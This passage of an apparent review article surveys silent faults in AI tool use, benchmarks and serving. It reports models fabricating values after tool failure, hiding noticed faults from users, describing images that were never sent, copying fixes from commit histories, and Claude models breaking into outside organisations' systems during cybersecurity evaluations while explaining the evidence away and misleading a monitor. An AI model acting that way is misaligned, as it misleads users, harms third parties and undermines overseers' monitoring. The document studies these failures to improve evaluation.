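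The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In runs where the larger model gave a wrong calculation as its answer, its reasoning mentioned some conflict 96.0% of the time and the correct value 64.2% of the time, but it warned the user in 6.9% of them. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned the correct value in 73.0% of such runs, and the model never warned the user in 355 runs. The figures for the correct value are more informative than the count of conflicts, which includes remarks about formatting and rounding.

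Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted altered search results or calculations included a warning, and one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, gave two thirds of those warnings. The models often noticed a problem and didn't report it, like an agent that silently works around a fault, but they also gave the user the wrong answer.

These results support the idea that reasoning models notice more than they report. With all three tools, both Qwen reasoning models adopted plausible wrong results less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, removing the chain of thought raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%. Reasoning therefore seems to improve the final answer somewhat, even if the agent says less about faults while working.

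### When there is no value to find

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions they could not answer correctly. The questions covered 16 fictional internal systems, such as a bank's or a hospital's, and each asked for one exact value. The software forced the model to call a tool, and every call returned something unusable, so the only honest response was to report that the lookup had failed.

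The main experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, on 688 questions. With a typical operator's prompt, 14.1% of its responses were dishonest. None were dishonest when the tool returned the status "error". When the status was "ok" but the value was missing or unusable, the rate averaged 18.8%, and it reached 45.3% when "[REDACTED]" replaced the value.

The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it invented a value, gave a false reason for refusing, or passed on an unusable value as if it were the answer, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!" Few users would believe an answer like that, so 45.3% probably overstates how often a user would be misled.

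Sethi and colleagues found that results that were cut short led to dishonesty only 3.5% of the time, but partial data was the worst fault in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. The likely reason for the difference is that Sethi and colleagues cut the result off before the requested value, which left an obvious gap, whereas half a table of sales can still look complete.

Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine popular frameworks for building agents. None of the prompts included instructions for handling a failed tool. With the prompt from CrewAI, one of the nine frameworks, the dishonesty rate was 24.7%.

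### Why the remedies disagree

Kraishan found that telling the agent to check its results had no effect, while other studies reported improvements from prompts and monitors.

| Study | Remedy | Outcome measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Briefly check every result against expectations | Agent treats silent corruption as a problem | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | If a result conflicts with what you know, use the tool again to verify it | Wrong calculation adopted | 40.2% | 30.4% |
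| Sethi and colleagues | Declare the retrieval OK or FAILED before answering | Dishonest response | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | Never state a value that no tool returned | Fabricated answer | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | Monitor that checks the agent's steps and answer | Fabricated answer | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Panthi and Abdelfattah | Automatic warning with a list of alternative tools | Task completed | 10.9% | 28.1% |

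These numbers don't show which remedy works best, because they measure outcomes that are too different to compare. Kraishan measured only what the agent said immediately after the fault, so the test could have missed an instruction that improved the final answer. It also covered only one wording of the instruction and two Claude models. But the wording was weak, because it gave the agent no standard for judging the result and didn't say what to do if the result looked wrong.

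Sun and colleagues had found that a similarly general disclaimer, with step-by-step reasoning, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81%. But GPT-3.5 had only one result to check, and it could check it by doing the sum itself.

Yang and colleagues told models to respond to a conflict by using the tool again. This cut adoption of wrong calculations by about half for GPT-5.4-nano but hardly changed it for Gemma-4-31B. In web search, average adoption of wrong results fell only from 75.4% to 70.0%, but the researchers had also altered the follow-up results, so searching again could not find the right answer. An independent source might help more.

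Telling models to compare each result with their own knowledge reduced adoption in search slightly more, to 67.6%, but lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Nearly all of that loss came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which began to reject good information.

The instruction from Sethi and colleagues had by far the largest effect. They attribute this to the named failure state, which allows the model to report failure instead of answering. An instruction to verify the result without that option left dishonesty at 6.5%. Their instruction also listed signs of an unusable result, including nulls, redactions and unreadable text, which may explain part of the effect. Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment didn't measure how often the model would declare FAILED when the data were good.

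None of these instructions helps the agent recognise a plausible result that is wrong. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the honesty instruction cut fabrication from 15% to 6% when permissions were denied, but the rate went from 38% to 40% when data were partial. The agents didn't know their data were incomplete, so they had no reason to think they were breaking the rule.

The monitor in the same study had a similar weakness. It combined a stronger model, which could step in after an error, with code that checked whether the figures in the answer appeared in the tool results or followed from them. When tools returned partial data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of those 324 runs because no error triggered it. The code would also accept a total computed from half of the rows, because that total follows from the rows the tool returned.

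Panthi and Abdelfattah's software looks for silent faults directly, using rules it learns from fault-free runs, such as that a price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the software attaches a warning that names the rule and lists other tools the agent could use. Without the list, agents did no better than with no warning, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 points. This fits the result for the named failure state, where the agent also needed something it could do next.

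The software caught only about 46% of the faults modelled on production incidents. It caught 83% of those where the wrong value broke a rule about structured data, but only 22% of those where the error was inside plausible text. The warnings didn't raise the completion rate on these faults. Most runs had completed despite the faults even without warnings, so the completion rate couldn't show much benefit.

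Sethi and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, which they haven't tested. The wrapper around a tool could turn nulls, redactions and unreadable values into explicit errors before they reach the model. Agents handle explicit errors much better, so this should help with results that are visibly unusable. To catch partial data, the wrapper would also need a measure of how much data to expect, such as a separate row count.

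## Evaluation harnesses that do not test what they claim to

An evaluation harness can lose data just as a tool's wrapper can. It has to deliver each question with its attachments, supply the environment the test describes, and grade the answer. If any of these steps fails silently, the harness still produces a percentage, which may be close to what everyone expected.

### Questions about images that never arrived

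In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", but supplied no images. GPT-5, acting as judge, labelled a response a "mirage" if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed doubt.

The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, as evaluation prompts often do, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. These models date from 2025, but the newest version of a model sometimes had a higher rate than older versions.

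The models invented specific details. Asked for the type of tissue on a slide that wasn't there, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers also told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. It named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and its common answers included heart attacks and melanoma.

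The models detected the missing image more often in their consumer apps than through the API, which evaluation harnesses use. The apps' advantage disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". A harness that records an attachment but fails to send it could easily produce such a prompt.

### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also ran ordinary benchmarks without their images. They define the mirage score as

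mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

MicroVQA has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 got 61.5% of them right with the images and 43.8% (456 questions) right without them. Its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without the images, is therefore 43.8/61.5, or about 71%. Across six benchmarks, the four models tested kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy when the images were removed.

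That average overstates how much the questions give away, because it includes lucky guesses. With five options, random guessing gets 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's results leaves 23.8/41.5, or 57%. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, a set of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that guessed at random whenever it had no image would get 50% right, so its mirage score could never be below 50%, even if the text revealed nothing. Asadi and colleagues emphasise that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. That is the same as a mirage score above 50%, so on VQA-RAD it is weak evidence that the text gives away answers.

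Still, 43.8% is far above chance, so a harness could lose images without anyone noticing. If a bug dropped the images from a tenth of the MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's expected score would fall by 0.1 × (61.5 − 43.8), or about 1.8 points. The standard error of a score on 1,042 questions is about 1.5 points, so the drop would look like ordinary variation. If the bug dropped every image, the score would look like that of a somewhat weaker model.

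Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it probably hadn't memorised the test. But it did train on the benchmark's own practice questions, and could have learned the habits of the people or software that wrote them. The result shows that ReXVQA's text gives away many answers, but not that the frontier models ignored the X-rays.

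Benchmark developers often screen for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This method seems to miss many of them. On all three benchmarks tested, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told the image was missing than when the image was removed without notice. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, it did worse in 23 subjects and better in five when told. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image uses hidden patterns it doesn't use when guessing, though they say they haven't identified the mechanism. MMMU-Pro's developers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the rest correctly without images.

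### A leaky benchmark and an unreported failure

These experiments support the claims that benchmarks leak answers through their text and that models don't report a failed upload. The first is a fault in the questions and the second is a fault in the models, so the two claims need different evidence.

The mirage score is evidence only for the first claim. Under the MicroVQA prompt, the model "MUST select exactly one answer", so reporting a missing image would have broken the rules. A model could have a high mirage score on MicroVQA and still report a failed upload to a doctor.

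The 200 questions without images are the evidence for the second claim. The text of some of them gives no clue to the answer. For example, when asked for the number on a licence plate it could not see, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for a similar distinction inside two open models. They compared responses to paraphrases of the same question about the same image. Some responses were nearly identical with and without the image, while for others the model had said it couldn't answer without the image. A simple classifier using differences in a model's internal activations told the two kinds apart in 96% to 97% of pairs on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain few clues. It did so in 71% to 76% of pairs on MedXpertQA, whose questions provide more context.

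Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that models sometimes answer from the text alone and sometimes form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. If so, rewriting the questions would help with the first problem but not the second. Their labels are only a proxy, since a model that gives the same response when the image is removed may still have used the image when it was present.

### What B-Clean removes

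Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean to fix leaky benchmarks. Each model being compared first takes the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right, and run all the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. An optional step trains a text-only model to find further questions with giveaway patterns. The table shows the results without that step.

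| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but many of those questions may have been fine. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore delete about half of a perfect five-option benchmark.

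B-Clean also makes the remaining scores too low, because it keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image. The model is therefore wrong again whenever the image doesn't change its answer. GPT-5.1 scores 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute, and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

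Even those comparisons are uncertain. Second and third place swapped on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, and Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that answers without visual evidence had inflated the original rankings. But the new gaps are 1.1 and 2.0 points, about five and ten questions, and could be due to chance.

### Tests that reject correct code

A grader that rejects correct answers should lower scores, but scores can still look normal if the models were trained on the answers. This seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024.

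Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. The harness then runs the project's own tests, which the model never sees. These tests were written to check one particular fix, so they can reject others that work equally well. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

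OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. In one problem they import a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentions. A correct solution that calls the function something else fails at once.
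- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One project had fixed three bugs in a function at the same time. The description covers one of them, but the tests check all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems it found are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because tests that accept wrong code produce passes and the audit concentrated on failures. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, where the research group reports its own runs of the benchmark, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and gives an earlier error estimate of 5% to 10%.

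OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. The problem's tests required an edit_only parameter that the description didn't explicitly specify. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

Passing a test like this is better evidence of memory than of skill, because a skilled model that has never seen the fix can only guess an arbitrary name. Suppose, for illustration, that such a model guesses correctly 2% of the time, and a model that remembers the fix passes 60% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model remembered the fix by 30. On a fair test, the same two models might pass 70% and 90% of the time, and a pass would multiply the odds by only about 1.3.

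This argument fails if the name follows from conventions in the surrounding code, so it needs independent evidence of memorisation. OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to extract details of each problem from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could recite the fix, including the line numbers, when given only a problem's identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the answers in training, but it doesn't show how many of their passes depended on having seen them.

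Memorisation also makes faulty tests harder to find. A test that rejects every honest solution eventually attracts attention, because its problem remains unsolved while models solve the others. Once a model passes the test from memory, the problem looks like an ordinary hard one. OpenAI started its search with the problems that o3 kept failing. If it had started with GPT-5.2's failures, it would probably have overlooked the 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved.

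### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

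These figures imply that models were passing broken tasks. The best model's 80.3% pass rate is 587 tasks. By the agents' count, 200 tasks are broken and only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little and accept incomplete work. The agents put 30 tasks in that category and the engineers 69. Even if the model passed all of them, it also passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. In those tasks, the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading.

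Some reviewers may have been too strict, and some models may have remembered the fixes. A model can also simply copy the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. The harness had left those solutions where the models could read them. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all history after the date of the bug report and blocks network access.

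The harness can affect scores even when the tests stay the same. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its environments, its token limits and the software models use to edit code. When it retested key models, their scores improved significantly, which means the earlier scores had partly reflected the limits of the harness.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would include the audit's results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaned subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful for SWE-Bench Pro, where the headline score covers both sound and broken tasks.

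### Errors in a mathematics benchmark

Similar faults occur in tests where each problem has only one right answer. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

Human reviewers then checked the problems, and the final share was higher, at 42% according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 147 of the original 350.

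The corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcement. Fixing the errors would raise scores if the old version had been marking correct answers wrong. The errors probably lasted so long because low scores on a famously difficult benchmark don't seem to need an explanation.

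An error can change the ranking of models as well as their scores, unless it lowers every model's score by about the same amount. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that flawed benchmarks can promote weaker models and penalise better ones. One of the causes it lists is formatting errors that make the grader reject correct answers.

### Offline tests with a live connection

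The harness can also run the test in the wrong environment, even when it delivers every question and grades every answer correctly. In 2026, Anthropic discovered such a fault in its capture-the-flag cybersecurity evaluations, in which the model has to find hidden information on another machine in a simulated network. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did. During some of the exercises, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations.

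Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, while Fortune (2026) attributes it to Irregular. Neither company knew about the open connection until late July, although the earliest incident in Anthropic's first report dated from April.

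An exercise's score does not depend on whether the network is sealed, so the scores did not reveal the problem. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and the first report covers six harmful runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either.

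On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic began reviewing its own evaluations two days later and found three incidents the next day in a scan of about 141,000 runs.

That scan was incomplete. It covered only runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, and Anthropic had an AI agent search them to save time. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a set of connected runs that the scan had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Limiting the scan to those runs was risky because the fault being investigated was a mistaken belief about which machines had internet access.

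The next scan depended much less on such beliefs. It covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage searched for signs of internet use, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

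### How the models explained the evidence away

The models had plenty of evidence that the connection was real. Anthropic showed the tool results from Claude Mythos 5's run, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly identified such a sign in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% of its actions it described the results as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't address the question.

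The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic asked the copies a direct question while the original model had a task to do. But an internal research model that spent a long time investigating whether its internet was real showed a similar bias. It labelled 31% of the evidence as real during the run, compared with 66% when a separate copy judged each piece in isolation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

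These explanations could also mislead another model. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than to an alignment failure, reasoning that the models believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. In one experiment, it edited the transcript just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, to make the environment look more real. The share of responses acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the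 model went ahead with the plan about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the connection was live stopped it from following its original plan, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative. The model's behaviour was therefore also at fault, although Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task can be solved, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way outside the environment. It also wants prompts to set limits with instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather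 than claims such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as simulated.

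## Faults in the software that serves the model

A benchmark score measures a model running on one particular software system. Users may access the same weights through a different system, and a fault in that system can make the answers worse.

To make a request, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for example, first assembles a prompt containing the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the conversation so far, and sets options such as how much the model should reason. A router then picks a server. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, each of which needs its own optimised code. According to Lockwood, who collects what Anthropic has disclosed about its systems, the company keeps separate servers for very long prompts. It also sends a session's later requests to the same server, which can then reuse cached work. The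 server computes a probability for every token that could come next, a sampler picks one, and the two steps repeat until the answer is complete.

### Three bugs in August 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs in its serving software and described them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

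| Bug | Began | Models | Share of requests | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | September 4 to 18 |
| Corrupted tokens | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | By September 2 |
| Faulty top-k selection | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published | September 4 to 12 |

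The routing bug sent some short requests to servers configured for prompts of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share of requests misrouted peaked two days later. The share was much lower on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which also offer Claude, at most 0.18% and 0.0004% respectively.

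About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, according to Anthropic. The router kept each session on the same server, so their follow-up messages would probably go there too, while other users noticed nothing unusual.

A misconfiguration of the TPU servers caused the corruption bug, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

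### A workaround that hid another bug

The third bug was in Claude's sampler, which ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and draws one of these at random. Ranking is slow when a model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a fast approximation, called approximate top-k, to find the most probable tokens. It was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but for some batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

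A model can sometimes recover when a faulty sampler loses the most likely token. In a hypothetical example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 after "The capital of France is". If the sampler loses that token, it might pick "the" instead, but the model can still continue with "city of Paris", and a benchmark would mark the answer correct.

In December 2024, engineers had noticed a related problem in which the TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, a setting at which the sampler should always pick that token. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The model computed probabilities in the 16-bit bf16 format, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. Two probabilities that are equal at 16 bits can differ at 32, so the most probable token could change from one step to another.

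In August 2025 the engineers deployed a fix for the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had also been masking the bug in approximate top-k. That bug was hard to reproduce because it appeared only sometimes, depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic eventually switched to exact top-k and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

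InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests and Anthropic's plan to rely more on evaluations. Unlike an evaluation, a unit test that compares approximate top-k with an exact ranking checks the sampler directly, so the model has no chance to recover from an error. But it would have missed this bug unless it ran with one of the affected batch sizes and configurations.

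### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, its engineers made spot checks, and it released changes first to small "canary" groups. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, Anthropic's own report, says the evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", which is an example of absorption by cancellation.

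A stray token in a benchmark answer may be an isolated fault. But a user whose session stays on the wrong server may get one degraded reply after another, and each becomes part of the prompt for the next. Users can therefore notice a fault that barely affects a benchmark of single questions.

Anthropic also acknowledges that it relied too much on noisy evaluations and did not run them continuously on its production systems. The second gap is particularly serious for routing bugs, because a test that bypasses the production router can't detect them, however many questions it includes.

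User reports were the best evidence, but they were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. On September 9, it listed two bugs as resolved on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate them. Three days later, it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

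### How recovery hides a drop

Anthropic has not published a recovery rate, so this calculation is only illustrative. If a fault hits 16% of the requests in a benchmark and the model recovers in 90% of them, the fault spoils at most 0.16 × 0.10, or 1.6%, of the answers and lowers the score by at most 1.6 points.

A test with 500 questions and a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points, which is more than the whole drop. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate the number of questions a comparison needs. For two runs on separate sets of questions, one with the fault and one without, the number per run is

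n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.016² ≈ 9,800.

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop.

Because n is inversely proportional to the square of the drop, a model that recovers 90% of the time makes the drop ten times smaller, so the test must be 100 times larger. Without any recovery, roughly 100 questions per run would be enough. When the routing bug affected only 0.8% of requests, the same recovery rate would have left a drop of 0.08 points, which would take about 3.9 million questions per run to detect.

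Engineers can reduce these numbers by using the same questions in both runs and comparing the results question by question. Questions with the same result in both runs then add no noise, and only the "flips", where one run is right and the other wrong, matter. The formula becomes approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × flip rate / drop².

Some flips occur without any fault. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) found that harmless changes, such as moving a model to different chips or running it again, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of results at temperature zero. Adding the 1.6% from the fault to the higher figure gives a flip rate of 4.4% and lowers n to about 1,350.

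The saving is much smaller when the sampler picks tokens at random, as it usually does for real users. When Kübler and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.3 on one large benchmark, about 20% of the results flipped. At that rate, the paired comparison would need about 6,600 questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour. He recommends averaging several answers to each question instead. About 660 questions with ten answers each would work, though the model would still have to produce 6,600 answers per run.

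Dropping questions that are unlikely to flip also saves computation. Of the 12,032 questions in that benchmark, 5,604 had the same result in all ten noisy runs. Removing them cut the test by almost half but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that a real degradation had caused.

Counting errors before the model can recover from them saves far more. Suppose a script checks replies for stray foreign characters and syntax errors, and flags 1% of them normally but 17% when the fault is present.

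| Comparison | Needed per run |
|---|---|
| Scores on separate questions | 9,800 |
| Scores on the same questions, random sampling | 6,600 |
| Scores on the same questions, temperature zero | 1,350 |
| Count of visible errors | about 50 |

Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test detects only the symptoms that engineers anticipated, and it might not flag a reply from a misconfigured long-context server. Engineers could detect that bug without examining any replies by counting the short requests that reach long-context servers.

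Real evaluations may need more questions than these formulas suggest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The true errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported, so an engineer who used the reported errors to plan a test would need about three to six times as many questions, assuming more questions could average out the extra noise.

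### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes in the software around the model. One was a bug, and the other two were deliberate but had bad effects.

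On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the application appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had resulted in slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change to users in the application. The software did what its developers intended, but users said they would rather have better answers by default. On April 7, Anthropic reversed the original decision, which it called the wrong tradeoff.

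Another deliberate change unexpectedly hurt performance. To make its wordy new model, Opus 4.7, more concise, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and the line went live on April 16. Investigators then used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the system prompt. On one evaluation, the word limits had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

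The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the evaluation, which Anthropic doesn't give. If each run had 500 separate questions and a score near 80%, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of 2.5 points, so a 3-point drop in one of several evaluations could easily be chance. Chance is less likely because the drop appeared in both models. Even if the result was a false alarm, removing one line did little harm.

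The true bug dates from March 26. Claude Code normally includes the model's earlier reasoning in each new request, which keeps the reasons for its previous edits available to the model. The server caches the conversation to avoid reprocessing it, but deletes the cached copy after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, the server would have to reprocess the whole conversation anyway, so Anthropic's engineers decided to clear the old reasoning once at that point to reduce the amount of text the server had to process.

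Instead, the code cleared all but the most recent block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the code deleted even the reasoning from the current turn. The repeated deletions also stopped the server from reusing its cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The model kept working from whatever was left, and no error message appeared. It still edited files and called tools, but it became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices.

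The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour and then continued for several turns. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions.

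Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on April 10. They later ran Anthropic's automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to the other relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case, but returning to a session after a long break is normal for Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, which should bring its internal testing closer to customers' use.

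## Ablations and deliberately degraded baselines

If a normal score can't show that a component works, an engineer can run an ablation, which means removing the component and seeing whether the score falls. In a degraded baseline, the engineer breaks part of the pipeline so badly that the run should fail, for example by replacing the reward with coin tosses. In either test, a score that doesn't fall is a warning sign.

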